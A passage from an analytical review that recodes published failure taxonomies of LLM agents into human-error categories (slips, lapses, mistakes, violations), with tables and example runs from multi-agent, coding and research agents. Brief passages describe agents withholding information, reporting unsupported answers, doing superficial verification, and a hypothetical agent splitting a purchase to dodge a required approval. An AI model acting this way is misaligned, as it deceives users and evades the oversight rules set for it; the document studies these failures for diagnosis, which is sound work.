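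Even the modes that look easiest to recode are uncertain. The paper's example of a reasoning-action mismatch is a HyperAgent run in which a navigator agent worked out a fix for a bug but sent the planner only a description of the relevant code. This omission resembles a lapse more than a slip. In another HyperAgent run, a navigator also devised a fix and did not report it, but the paper labels that failure as information withholding and disobeying the role specification. Finding a fix was not part of the navigator's job, so its role may even have required leaving the fix out.

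Task derailment has a closer human parallel than its row in the table suggests. One AG2 problem asks how much John spent at a market after he arrived with $10,000 and bought three goats and two cows. The agents correctly calculated $4,500, then worked out what he had left and answered $5,500. By the five questions this was a rule-based mistake, because the agent stated its plan to find the remainder and carried it out. But it also looks like a strong habit intrusion, much like the bus driver's, because such problems very often end by asking "How much is left?" Counting derailments as slips would raise the upper bound for slips to 20.6 per cent.

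### Failures between agents

Human-factors researchers usually treat coordination failures separately from individual error. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) from Reason's work to analyse US naval aviation accidents. It has four levels: unsafe acts, preconditions for unsafe acts, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. A pilot's errors and violations are unsafe acts, while poor communication within the crew is a precondition because it makes an unsafe act more likely or harder to correct.

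In the phone run, entering the email address would be the unsafe act and the vague report would be poor crew coordination. The nearest thing to an organisational influence is the design decision to give one agent an app's documentation and another the user's details. A developer who treated the whole failure as the phone agent's mistake would look for a better model or prompt for that agent. Using the HFACS levels, the developer could also consider requiring every failed tool call to come with the relevant documentation, which might work whatever the agent understood.

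Coordination also affects whether a team recovers from an error one member has made. Kunihide Sasou and Reason argued in 1999 that someone has to detect the error, point it out and get it corrected, and that a team can fail at any of these steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of at which of these steps agents fail, using Claude's annotations of 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 72 per cent of the runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31 per cent of runs, but no response removed the error.

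These figures cannot show how often agents recover, because they come only from failed runs, and a team that corrected its error would often have succeeded and been excluded. But they suggest that many failing teams already have the information they need.

*Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which agents were building a command-line tool for transferring files. A reviewer asked for support for interrupted transfers and a check for incomplete files. The tester had access to this request through a shared message pool, but added tests for an unrelated function instead, and the next review accepted them.

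How agents are connected also seems to affect which failures occur. In 851 traces from the MAST dataset, Liu and colleagues found that agents withheld and ignored information more often than expected in layered pipelines, where each agent passes its work to the next. Systems with a central coordinator had more verification failures. Each system in that dataset has its own arrangement and tasks, so the arrangement alone may not explain the difference. However, the pattern was broadly the same in 408 further traces where all four arrangements ran on the same code. Such effects belong at the organisational level of HFACS, and labelling a single agent's action would not capture them.

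### Failures of checking

The verification modes fit Reason's account more directly. An agent that runs no test fails at the checking, or monitoring, stage, the last of the four at which he says a step can be left out. This doesn't settle the type of error, because a checker can forget a test, knowingly skip it or choose a bad one. Cemri and colleagues found that many verifier agents only checked whether code compiled or contained leftover to-do comments, although their prompts asked for thorough verification.

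A verification label usually describes a second failure, because the checker missed an earlier error. In a MetaGPT run, the programmer agent wrote the movement rules for pawns in a chess game and left a comment to add the other pieces later. The tests did not cover the movement rules for those pieces. The missing rules and the missing tests need different fixes, but a count of verification failures includes only the missing tests.

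The students in Allwood's study similarly caught most of their execution errors but none of their skipped steps. Compiling the chess program could reveal a typing error but not a missing rule for bishops. A verifier would have to compare the program with a list of requirements written before the code.

### What separates failed runs from successful ones

Failure labels also turn up in successful runs, so a common type of failure may do little harm. Cemri and colleagues compared failed and successful runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT without telling the judge which runs had succeeded. MetaGPT disobeyed the task specification in a third of its successful runs and only a sixth of its failed ones. Cemri and colleagues conclude that agents withhold information or fail to recognise when to stop almost only in failed runs. But the comparison appears to rest on 30 runs of each system, so the rates for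 withheld information (5 per cent of failed ChatDev runs and 5.6 per cent of failed MetaGPT runs) would each correspond to one run.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, based on debates among open-weight models. Three to seven agents usually answered a question independently, then read each other's answers and revised their own for up to five rounds. The questions covered medicine, finance, ethics, programming and other fields. Language models sorted the errors in 3,211 failed debates into 26 detailed classes, called leaf labels, under six broad headings. For comparison, Pitre and colleagues labelled 500 debates that ended with the right answer.

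| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning or understanding of the task | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Reaching a group decision | 51% | 93% |
| Recovery from an error | 37% | 94% |
| Persistent wrong framing (a recovery error) | 8% | 60% |
| Premature consensus (a group-decision error) | 20% | 71% |

At least one error occurred in 91 per cent of the successful debates. Errors of reasoning and evidence were as common in successful debates as in failed ones. But persistent wrong framing, in which agents keep a flawed interpretation after someone has offered a better one, was 7.5 times as common in failed debates. Pitre and colleagues conclude that successful groups also make mistakes but recover from them.

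The support for this conclusion is weaker than the table suggests. The labelling model was told that the failed debates had failed and had to explain why, whereas for the successful ones it listed any errors it found without being told the outcome. Some definitions also depend partly on the outcome. For example, a recovery failure means that the group did not repair its error or keep the better-supported answer, so the label is hard to apply to a group that finished with the right answer.

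Pitre and colleagues avoid most of these problems in a smaller test in the same paper. They took 152 questions that had each produced one correct and one incorrect debate, and had a model label both debates without access to the outcome. Premature consensus appeared in 134 of the 304 debates, split almost evenly between correct and incorrect ones. Failed recovery after a disagreement, redefined so that it no longer depended on the right answer, was also split almost evenly. The large gap in premature consensus therefore probably comes mostly from the labelling method or from harder questions. The matched test did not include persistent wrong framing, so it is unclear how much of the gap in that category is real.

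The agents' answers give firmer evidence because they can be assessed without failure labels. Groups reached the right answer only about a third of the time when most agents started the debate with a wrong one, and lost the right answer in about 9 per cent of cases when most started with it. They overrode a correct minority in 11.4 per cent of debates with three agents and 17.7 per cent with seven. Similarly, in aviation, a co-pilot may notice an error but the captain carries on. Crew training teaches junior members to speak up and captains to listen, but in these debates the minority had already spoken.

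Information withholding appears to be rare. Poor information sharing affected 29 of the 3,211 failed debates, or 0.9 per cent, close to its 0.8 per cent share of labels in MAST. Debating agents automatically see each other's answers, so they have few opportunities to withhold anything. In both datasets, a judge may also overlook a withheld fact because no agent mentioned it, which would make the counts too low.

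### MAST on newer models

The closest thing to an update of MAST is *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (2026), in which Sebin, Jha and colleagues labelled 310 traces of an agent that diagnoses faults in cloud services. The study covers three newer models. In the table below, recall is roughly the share of the true causes that the agent found. The last two columns show how often each failure mode occurred, but the rates do not all have the same base. Kimi-K2's 92 per cent, for instance, refers only to failed runs.

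| Model | Mean recall | Modes per failed run | Lost history | Reasoning-action mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.5% | 2.6 | 0% | 31% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.6% | 4.7 | 7% | 92% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.4% | 5.3 | 24% | 94% |

The strongest model showed fewer kinds of failure in a single run and never lost the conversation history. Its main weakness was incorrect verification, because it often stopped without confirming its diagnosis. Step repetition appeared in over 90 per cent of Kimi-K2's successful runs. An agent doing this work may have to query the same measurement several times to see whether a service is recovering, so the recoding above allows for repetition that is not an error.

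Sebin and colleagues count runs in their mismatch rate of above 90 per cent, whereas the poker study in the previous section counted decisions and found that models departed from a clearly stated one in less than 2 per cent of cases. If an agent contradicted its plan in 1.8 per cent of steps, independently each time, a 50-step run would contain at least one contradiction about 60 per cent of the time. The label also seems broader than a slip. Sebin and colleagues apply it when Kimi-K2 identifies the right next step and then runs a redundant command, which may waste time without contradicting the plan. They also list both mismatches and incorrect verification as fatal in one part of their article and recoverable in another, so the labels do not reliably show which error ended a run.

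Other recent studies have had to adapt MAST to their own systems:

- In *TeamBench* (2026), agents communicate through files in a single pass, so the modes that depend on a longer dialogue do not apply. The smallest open models there failed mainly because they wrote malformed tool calls, used up their output limit before acting or left out a required sign-off file.
- *MAADBench* (2026) adds a class for agent capability and another for error propagation. Any failure that follows from an earlier failed action goes into the latter, which avoids counting the consequences of one error as new errors.
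- *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which studies when an agent should consult a stronger model, assigns each failed run one main mode. It cautions that several inter-agent modes can occur only if the agents communicate at all.

These changes make it difficult to compare shares across studies or see a trend over time. The rates that *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists for its own traces match the original MAST shares to the decimal, so they cannot count as independent evidence.

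### Better systems or better models

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone will not remove all the failures in MAST. They compare multi-agent systems to organisations, which can fail because of bad structure even when their members are capable. To support this conjecture, they changed the design of two systems while keeping the models the same.

The first test used ChatDev on 32 programming tasks. Rewriting the role prompts, partly so that only senior agents could end a conversation, raised the success rate from 25.0 to 34.4 per cent. In a redesigned version, work went back for revision until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that it satisfied all the reviews, and the success rate rose to 40.6 per cent. These gains over the original system amount to three and five extra tasks. Even if the redesigned system lost none of the original successes, a sign test on five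 changed results gives a p-value of 0.06, so chance remains a plausible explanation. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, the redesign raised the score only from 89.6 to 91.5 per cent.

Clearer roles may not explain the smaller gain either, because the new prompts also told the tester to check edge cases. In the judge's counts, role violations fell from 84 to 73, a percentage drop similar to that of most other modes. Missing or incomplete verification fell from 40 to 26, the largest percentage drop. This suggests better testing at least as much as clearer roles, though the counts may be unreliable because 12 of the 14 modes started at nearly the same number.

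The AG2 results are statistically stronger because they come from 200 maths exercises and six repetitions. A better-structured prompt with a verification step raised accuracy by about five points with both GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Splitting the work among a solver, a coder and a verifier raised GPT-4o's accuracy by about as much but did not clearly help GPT-4. Pitre and colleagues compared setups that differed in only one respect and also found no detectable effect from explicit roles. Access to retrieved evidence cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent.

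So design can matter a great deal, but none of these experiments tests the conjecture, because they show what happens when the design improves and the model stays the same. A direct test has to change the model and keep the system fixed. The MAST paper contains such a comparison in an appendix, with 100 runs for each combination of two systems and two models:

| Failure mode | ChatDev, CodeLlama-7B | ChatDev, Qwen-32B | MetaGPT, CodeLlama-7B | MetaGPT, Qwen-32B |
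|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | 97 | 96 | 99 | 35 |
| Unaware of termination conditions | 97 | 94 | 76 | 3 |
| Loss of conversation history | 46 | 1 | 23 | 0 |
| Reasoning-action mismatch | 93 | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| No or incomplete verification | 67 | 16 | 55 | 51 |

In ChatDev, the stronger model almost never lost the conversation history and had far fewer mismatches than the weaker one, but it repeated steps and failed to recognize when to stop about as often. In MetaGPT, the same model rarely failed to recognize when to stop. Problems with stopping therefore seem to depend heavily on the system, as the conjecture predicts, while lost history depends mainly on the model. With the stronger model, verification was missing much less often in ChatDev but about as often in MetaGPT.

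Training the model can also improve coordination. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on a game in which each agent sees only part of a table of ratings and the team must choose the best option. The training rewarded agents for sharing useful ratings, asking for missing ones and using what they received. Afterwards, the models shared more of their private evidence and ignored teammates' input less often, and all three improved on seven collaboration tasks they had not seen in training. Cemri and colleagues had suggested such targeted training, and the result fits their view that general improvements in models may not be enough, but it also shows that an inter-agent failure need not be a flaw in the system's design.

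None of these studies reran the seven MAST systems with a leading model from late 2026, so the conjecture remains open for current models. Agents may differ from people in how their errors change with skill. People make slips most often in well-practised work, so skill does not remove them. In the existing comparisons, the more capable models generally had fewer cases of lost history and reasoning-action mismatch, the failure modes closest to lapses and slips.

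## Annotated traces of single agents and tool use: plan, execution and tool-call failures

MAST's labels rarely show whether an agent had a bad plan or failed to carry out a good one. The Microsoft taxonomy by Barke and colleagues distinguishes the two better, because its annotators had to judge the plan. It covers single agents as well as multi-agent systems, and each of its 170 failed runs has one label, for the critical failure.

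### Whose plan was wrong

Two of the nine classes depend on whether the plan was correct. In an instruction or plan adherence failure, the agent has the right goal but skips a required step, changes the order or adds something unnecessary. In an intent-plan misalignment, the agent misunderstands what the user wants and pursues the wrong goal or breaks a key constraint. The taxonomy's checklist separates the two with questions such as whether the agent's goal matches the user's and whether the agent already had all the information it needed.

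This is close to Reason's test of whether the actions went as planned, but Reason's test compares the actions with the person's own plan, while the checklist compares them with what the policy, the task or the orchestrator required. If an agent misreads the policy, plans accordingly and carries out that plan exactly, it still counts as an adherence failure. In the earlier example of the forbidden refund for a clearance lamp, the slip, the rule-based mistake and the violation would probably all get this label.

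The table shows how often each class was the critical failure. Flash is a multi-agent system that works through troubleshooting guides to diagnose recurring faults in cloud services. The held-out runs come from MAST and another public dataset, Who&When. The last column converts the percentages back into numbers of runs.

| Class | τ-bench | Flash | Magentic-One | Held-out | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
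| Misinterpretation of tool output | 20.5% | 33.3% | 34.1% | 33.3% | 52 |
| Instruction or plan adherence failure | 20.5% | 23.8% | 18.2% | 33.3% | 41 |
| Under-specified user intent | 33.3% | 19.0% | 0% | 0% | 21 |
| Invention of new information | 2.6% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 17.8% | 17 |
| Intent-plan misalignment | 15.4% | 0% | 9.1% | 6.7% | 13 |
| Guardrails triggered | 0% | 0% | 20.5% | 2.2% | 10 |
| System failure | 2.6% | 14.3% | 2.3% | 0% | 8 |
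| Intent not supported | 5.1% | 0% | 6.8% | 2.2% | 6 |
| Invalid invocation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.2% | 1 |
| All failed runs | 39 | 42 | 44 | 45 | 170 |

The classes add up to 169 runs because the held-out percentages do not account for one run. Misreading a tool's output is the largest class overall, and clearly wrong plans are much rarer than departures from a required plan. The totals depend on how many runs came from each group, so they are weak evidence about agents in general.

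### Failures with no clearly erring agent

In four of the classes, the label points to something outside the agent. The user left out necessary information, no tool could do what the user asked, a safety policy or website blocked the way, or a service was down. Adding these up in the order under-specified intent, unsupported intent, guardrails and system failure gives:

- τ-bench: 33.3 + 5.1 + 0 + 2.6 = 41.0 per cent
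- Flash: 19.0 + 0 + 0 + 14.3 = 33.3 per cent
- Magentic-One: 0 + 6.8 + 20.5 + 2.3 = 29.6 per cent
- Held-out runs: 0 + 2.2 + 2.2 + 0 = 4.4 per cent

Together these are 45 of the 170 runs, or 26 per cent. The differences between groups probably come more from the agents' environments than from the agents themselves. Flash depends on live cloud services, and Magentic-One browses real websites, which may require a login or block automated visitors. Many of the held-out tasks are self-contained programming or maths problems, with fewer outside obstacles.

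The τ-bench figure is the most debatable, because most of it comes from under-specified requests. Under the checklist, a failure belongs to that class if the agent went ahead without the missing information or failed to ask for it when needed, so the label already describes something the agent did. In τ-bench the agent was talking to a simulated customer, so it usually had someone to ask. If every failure in this class counts as the agent's mistake, the share of failures with no erring agent falls to 7.7 per cent in τ-bench, 14.3 per cent in Flash and 14 per cent across all runs.

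Failing to ask seems to be a mistake when the agent could have noticed that information was missing and someone could have supplied it. A pharmacist who guesses at an illegible dose on a prescription has made a mistake, even though the doctor's handwriting caused the problem. An agent working through a troubleshooting guide at night may have nobody to ask. It also shouldn't ask about every small ambiguity, since users would soon stop delegating anything to it. The agent has the most reason to ask when a wrong guess would be harmful or hard to undo, as with cancelling an order. If its instructions require it to confirm such details, and it acknowledges this but goes ahead without confirming, the failure is a violation.

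An agent can also respond badly to an obstacle it did not cause. In one Magentic-One run, a safety filter blocked a request at step 51, and the orchestrator then gave a final answer unsupported by anything it had found. The annotators placed the critical failure before the block, when the orchestrator wrongly assumed that a PDF had downloaded and planned the rest of the task around it.

### Recoding the nine classes

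| Class | Possible human classes | What would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation of tool output | Slip, mistake | Whether the model reads the same output correctly on its own |
| Instruction or plan adherence failure | Slip, lapse, mistake, violation | The agent's own plan, its context and any acknowledgement of the instruction |
| Under-specified user intent | Mistake, violation, no error | Whether anyone could have answered, and whether the agent had an instruction to ask |
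| Invention of new information | Lapse, mistake, or possibly no human class | Whether the true information had been in the context |
| Intent-plan misalignment | Mistake | A separate test, to tell the two kinds of mistake apart |
| Guardrails triggered | No error | Whether the agent responded sensibly to the block |
| System failure | No error | Whether the agent responded sensibly to the outage |
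| Intent not supported | No error | Whether the agent admitted that it had no suitable tool |
| Invalid invocation | Slip, lapse, mistake | The tool's documentation and whether the agent could see it |

Only intent-plan misalignment corresponds to a single kind of error in Reason's scheme. It accounts for just 13 runs, and the annotators' notes do not always fit its definition. In one Magentic-One run with 22 marked failures, the browsing agent repeatedly failed to find information for a specified date, and the orchestrator then kept trying to get the answer by email. The annotators labelled those attempts as misunderstandings of the user's intent, but their notes also call email a poor strategy. An agent can understand a request and still choose a poor way to meet it. Misunderstanding a request and choosing a poor strategy are both mistakes in Reason's sense, but clearer instructions would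 help only with the misunderstanding.

Misread output is harder to classify. When the τ-bench agent miscounted the available T-shirts, it had the data in its context and presumably meant to report the right number. Allwood counted his students' miscalculations as execution errors, which would make the miscount a slip. But if an agent then acts on the wrong number, its plan is based on a false belief, which looks like a mistake. The five questions used in this recoding do not settle which it is, because they are about whether the agent lost or misapplied an instruction and barely cover misread facts.

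Errors labelled as invented information can be quite ordinary. In another Magentic-One run, an agent saved a research paper to one location and then tried to open it at another, under the name "path_to_july_2020_paper.pdf". No such file existed, and the run never recovered. The annotators labelled this wrong tool-call argument as invention. The name looks like a placeholder from sample code, so the agent may have replaced the real path with a familiar pattern, much as people slip into a frequent routine, or it may have lost the real path from its context.

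Barke and colleagues also ran their automatic labeller on 1,022 MAST traces. Adherence failures were the most common class overall, and 7.6 per cent of the traces received a label with no MAST equivalent, such as a system failure or an invalid call. That small share is consistent with the held-out sample, but the labeller matched the human label for the failure class in only about half to two-thirds of the runs they tested it on.

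### Every error in the trace

Labeling only the critical failure leaves out errors that an agent recovers from or that do little harm. In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four annotators instead marked every error they found in 148 traces. Most of the traces came from a system in which a manager agent and a search agent, both running o3-mini, answered research questions. The rest came from a single agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that tried to fix software bugs.

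Its 20 error classes fall into three groups. Reasoning errors include hallucinating, misreading tool output, choosing the wrong tool, formatting output badly and not following instructions. Planning and coordination errors include losing track of context, drifting from the goal and repeating tool calls needlessly. System execution errors include missing access keys, rate limits and timeouts.

The annotators found 841 errors, an average of 5.7 per trace. Badly formatted output and failures to follow instructions made up 353 of them, or 42 per cent, while system errors were rare. The annotators rated about 44 per cent of the output errors as low impact. The researchers had added limits on output length to the coding agent's prompt, partly to provoke errors, so the count overstates how often such an agent would break instructions in ordinary use.

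Hallucinations can be text-only or tool-related. Text-only hallucinations are statements that conflict with facts about the world or have no support. Tool-related hallucinations are about the agent's tools. For example, the agent may make up a result or claim that a tool can do something it can't. A false belief about the world or about a tool can be a knowledge-based mistake, like the junior doctor's ignorance of how kidney disease affects a dose. An invented tool result is harder to place in Reason's scheme, and may be a kind of failure that people do not share.

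In one trace, the coding agent seems to have expected a list of files from a tool that returned one long piece of text. When it asked for the first 20 entries, it got the first 20 characters, each on its own line. The annotators labelled that step as both a formatting error and a waste of resources. The agent then remarked, without checking, that the result did not seem to contain file paths, and the annotators labelled this a text-only hallucination. In Reason's terms, all three labels probably go back to one mistake about what the tool returned, so counting labels would overstate the number of separate errors.

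Another example is one of the clearest slips in these datasets. An agent wrote that it would call the search agent with a detailed task, but its code only printed the task, so the search agent never received it. Deshpande and colleagues classify this as a tool selection error, along with cases in which an agent deliberately picks an unsuitable tool. Better tool descriptions might help in those cases, but this agent had already named the right tool. Checking that the code contained the announced call would have caught the slip.

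### Decisive errors in coding agents

The most detailed evidence on root causes comes from agents that type commands into a computer's command line and read the replies. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,794 runs on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test that automatically checks the finished work to decide whether a run passes. The runs covered seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each in three scaffolds. A language model drafted the labels, and two people reviewed every failed run before finalizing the labels.

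For each of the 1,184 failed runs, the annotators looked for the decisive error, the one that determined the failure. This need not be the first error in the run. It also differs slightly from a critical failure, because the agent may still have a few steps in which to recover. The right-hand column below is a recoding and not part of the study.

| Root cause | Share | Meaning | Closest human class |
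|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | 30.7% | Acts on an unchecked assumption about the task or computer | Mistake |
| Knowledge gap | 24.0% | Lacks the necessary knowledge of the subject or a tool | Knowledge-based mistake |
| Specification neglect | 14.9% | Ignores or forgets a stated requirement | Lapse, mistake or violation |
| Capability limitation | 8.8% | Chooses a reasonable strategy but carries it out wrongly | Slip, lapse or lack of skill |
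| Environment blocker | 8.8% | Meets an obstacle outside its control | No error |
| Output misreading | 4.4% | Misinterprets a result or error message | Slip or mistake |
| Ignored signal | 4.1% | Carries on despite evidence against its assumption | Mistake |
| Premature action | 3.7% | Acts before making basic checks | Lapse, mistake or violation |
| Other | 0.6% | Fits none of these | Unclear |

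On this reading, mistakes make up at least 58.8 per cent of decisive errors, and slips and lapses together make up at most 31.8 per cent. These bounds are much narrower than those from MAST. The main uncertainty is whether some false premises arose because an earlier fact had dropped out of the context, which would make those cases lapses.

The label for neglected specifications doesn't account for intention. Its wording, "ignores or forgets", combines two kinds of failure that Reason spent much of his work separating. Repeating the requirement near the end of the prompt might help an agent that forgot it, but would help less if the agent saw the requirement and decided it was not worth the trouble.

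The annotators inferred knowledge gaps from the failed run, without testing whether the model could answer correctly when asked separately. In the flight emergencies described earlier, models often performed a step in one run that they left out of another. Some models that seemed to lack knowledge may therefore have had it but not used it. Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents fail more often by misusing available information (57.9 per cent) than by lacking knowledge or ability (32.8 per cent), and better tests of knowledge might widen that difference.

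A run by Gemini 2.5 Pro illustrates the false premise. The task was to create a shared folder in a system directory. The agent put "sudo", which runs a command with administrator's rights, in front of its command and got an error saying that sudo was not found. It concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder. The error meant only that the sudo program was missing, and later output suggests that the agent was already running as the administrator. The agent then created the folder in the wrong place, though it set all the access rules correctly and checked them.

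This was probably a rule-based mistake. On an ordinary computer, needing sudo is a good sign that a user lacks administrator rights, but not in a stripped-down test environment where the agent starts with full rights. The final check could not reveal the problem because the agent inspected the folder it had made instead of the one in the request.

Slips may still be common in these runs. The table counts only errors that caused a run to fail, and 71 per cent of successful runs contained an error from which the agent recovered. If agents recover from slips more easily than from bad assumptions, mistakes will dominate any count of such errors, even if slips are more frequent. The study did not sort recovered errors by cause, so this is a guess.

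### How early the decisive error comes

The median failed run lasted 27 steps, but the median decisive error came at step 7. By about step 12, half of the runs had passed the point from which they never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble typically appeared around step 16. These are separate medians, so the gaps between them do not describe a typical run. In 39 per cent of cases the decisive error left no steps in which to recover, while 239 runs remained recoverable for more than ten steps.

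An agent can miss an error when the computer gives no warning. In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a repository, a folder whose changes the program Git records. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without an error message. The agent assumed the command had worked and built every page in the wrong folder. The problem surfaced only at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work and Git reported that the folder was not a repository. Checking the current folder at step 3 would have exposed the problem.

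Watching the agent from outside does not easily replace such checks, because an agent that has forgotten a requirement can look competent to anyone who does not know the requirement. Zhao and colleagues gave another model only the opening part of each run and asked whether the failure was already settled. Among failures in which the agent had neglected a requirement, the model caught 3 per cent when given only the name of the task and 22 per cent when given a list of the task's requirements.

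Visible error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74 and 72 per cent). Agents responded to at least one signal in 92 per cent of the successful runs, but in only 37 per cent of the failed runs before they became unrecoverable. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that recovery depends on acting on the evidence. That is plausible, but the comparison favours the successful runs because agents could respond at any point in them, while many failed runs had only a step or two before they became unrecoverable.

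Most agents carried on after failure was certain. In 24 per cent of failed runs, they mainly tried to repair the wrong problem, and these attempts took up 39 per cent of wasted steps. A wrong diagnosis is a mistake in the categories of human error, and repeating the repair more carefully does not help. Agents debating each other similarly persisted with a wrong framing. Stopping was less common, at 18 per cent.

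### Commitment to a wrong candidate

Research agents, which search the web, read sources and combine what they find into an answer, show the same pattern. For *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 2,790 runs by giving 465 questions to three models, each in two scaffolds. They divided each run into spans, or stretches of work with a single local aim, such as checking a source. Language models proposed possible errors, and human experts accepted, corrected or rejected them.

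A span counts as an error if the agent introduces, relies on or finalises a mistaken or unsupported judgement that affects the path to its answer. Failed searches and tentative guesses do not count by themselves. At least one error appeared in 97.3 per cent of failed runs and 36.9 per cent of successful ones, so an agent can reach the right answer on weak evidence.

The 18 types of fault fall into six families: constraints, searching, evidence, matching facts to the right person or thing, processing information and controlling the work. Gaps in evidence are the most frequent fault, but runs with such gaps failed less often than runs with some rarer faults, including missed checks, misread constraints and clinging to an early candidate.

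Only 2.9 per cent of retrieval spans are erroneous, compared with 60.5 per cent of decision spans and 51.8 per cent of final-answer spans. The definition of an error contributes to this gap, because a fruitless search does not count as an error, while a final answer that repeats an earlier error counts as a new one. Agents are therefore unlikely to be that much better at searching than at deciding. The figures still suggest that the harm usually begins when an agent accepts something as true, and much less often when it searches for information.

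In one run, the agent had to identify a snooker match from clues about both players and the referee. It settled on the final of the 2021 UK Championship before checking all the clues. One clue gave a range of years in which the loser had turned professional. The agent found that Zhao Xintong turned professional in 2016 and took the clue as confirmed, although Zhao had won that match. It then spent several spans looking up the referee and never reconsidered its choice of match.

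The agent had already chosen its candidate and was looking for facts to confirm the choice when it used the winner's date for the loser. On its own, the wrong date looks like a slip, but the annotators marked the early commitment as the first error. Reason would probably call that commitment a mistake of applying a familiar pattern too soon, like the family doctor who diagnoses one more case of flu. Fixing only the confusion between the players would leave the agent free to find another doubtful fact to support the wrong match.

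The first error in failed research runs tended to come either very early or very late, while the decisive error in coding runs usually came in the first quarter. The studies measured different things, since a first error need not decide the outcome. Research agents can also easily make errors late in a run, when they have to turn incomplete evidence into an answer.

### Unfamiliar professional work

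Knowledge matters more when tasks come from specialised occupations. *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark by Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), contains 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, from financial filings to instructions for machine tools. Experts based most of them on work they had already done, and programs score the finished files wherever possible. For example, an agent might have to produce a cutting path in the software engineers use, and it gets no credit if the tool would collide with the workpiece.

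The benchmark's failure analysis covers one system, Claude Code running Opus 4.7, which fully solved 13.2 per cent of the public tasks. Failures of understanding or approach made up about three-quarters of the failed runs. Sun and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is a lack of knowledge of the field, not an inability to carry out steps. They note that agents without this knowledge tended to write makeshift scripts instead of using the intended professional software.

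Read this way, most of these failures would be knowledge-based mistakes. But the agents may have used scripts for another reason. Graphical software is the main tool in 34 per cent of the public tasks, yet most of the systems tested rarely used graphical controls. An agent may know which program an engineer would open and still write scripts because its training involved far more code than graphical work. That would be a rule-based mistake, in which the agent uses a method that usually works well when another would suit the task better. Asking the same model which software an expert would use, without asking it to do the task, could distinguish between the two explanations.

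The emphasis on missing knowledge seems to conflict with the Terminal-Bench study, in which misused information was the larger problem. The difference in tasks may explain this, since models' training data contains much more text about command lines than about, say, programming a milling machine. Under Reason's scheme, we would expect people to make fewer knowledge-based mistakes as they gain experience, and to fail more often in applying what they know. The two studies fit that pattern, but they are weak evidence for it because they used different models, tasks and definitions.

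### One wrong argument, several kinds of error

Many failures in this section involved a tool call, but "tool-call error" describes where a problem appeared and does not correspond to any one human category. Early work concentrated on the form of the call. In 2024, Kokane, Zhu and colleagues listed seven types of error in a benchmark now called ToolScan: a wrong function name; a wrong argument name, type or value; a badly formatted call; a repeated call; and too few calls. These types help identify what to correct in the text of a call, but not why the model wrote it.

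Suppose an agent has to book a meeting for 15:00 in London in July. The calendar tool takes times in UTC, which is an hour behind London in summer, so the right value is 14:00. The agent sends 15:00, and the meeting appears in the calendar an hour late. ToolScan would probably record a wrong argument value, whatever caused the error.

| How the wrong time arose | Human class | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
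| The agent writes that it will send 14:00, then sends 15:00 | Slip | Compare the call with the stated plan |
| It read that the tool uses UTC, but the scaffold later removed the documentation | Lapse | Keep the documentation in the context |
| The documentation is in the context, but the agent takes "time zone" to mean the organiser's | Rule-based mistake if it reads the line correctly on its own; otherwise knowledge-based | Rename the argument "start time in UTC" |
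| It sends 15:00 with an invented time-zone setting, which the tool silently ignores | Knowledge-based mistake if it had no documentation; rule-based if it copied the habit of another tool | Make the tool reject unknown settings |

Different tool-call arguments could produce a violation. For example, an agent might acknowledge that purchases above €500 need a manager's approval and then enter one large purchase as two smaller ones, using two well-formed calls.

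Some taxonomies do separate some kinds of tool-use failure. *Diagnosing with Insights* distinguishes three: an action mismatch, in which the agent's choice of action contradicts its reasoning; an incorrect call; and a fault while the tool is running. A fault in the tool may involve no error by the agent. An action mismatch sounds like a slip, but the label could also cover bad plans carried out faithfully, because the criteria in the detection prompt include whether the chosen tool suits the task and advances it. The study's dataset can't show how common each type is, because the researchers inserted the failures deliberately.

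Malformed calls, with a missing field or broken syntax, are now a minor cause of failure in the available samples. An invalid call was the critical failure in one of the 170 Microsoft runs. The τ-bench runs among them, which used the 2024 model GPT-4o, contained none. The root causes for the coding agents don't include a class for malformed commands either, although some could fall under knowledge gaps. The clearest exception is the smallest open models in *TeamBench*, which often failed because they could not write a valid call.

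None of these figures is a rate per call. An agent that leaves out a field usually gets an error message at once and can try again, so a malformed call seldom becomes the critical failure. A call with a plausible but wrong value produces no error message. For example, if the agent enters 15:00 instead of 14:00, the calendar accepts the entry and the agent tells the user that the meeting is booked.

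## How reliable the failure labels are

Recoding an agent's failure into one of Reason's classes starts from someone else's label. If an annotator mislabels a miscounted tool result as a departure from the plan, anyone recoding that failure will search the context for a lost instruction and never consider that the model counted wrong. The reliability of the original labels therefore limits every estimate in the last two sections.

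### Agreement between human annotators

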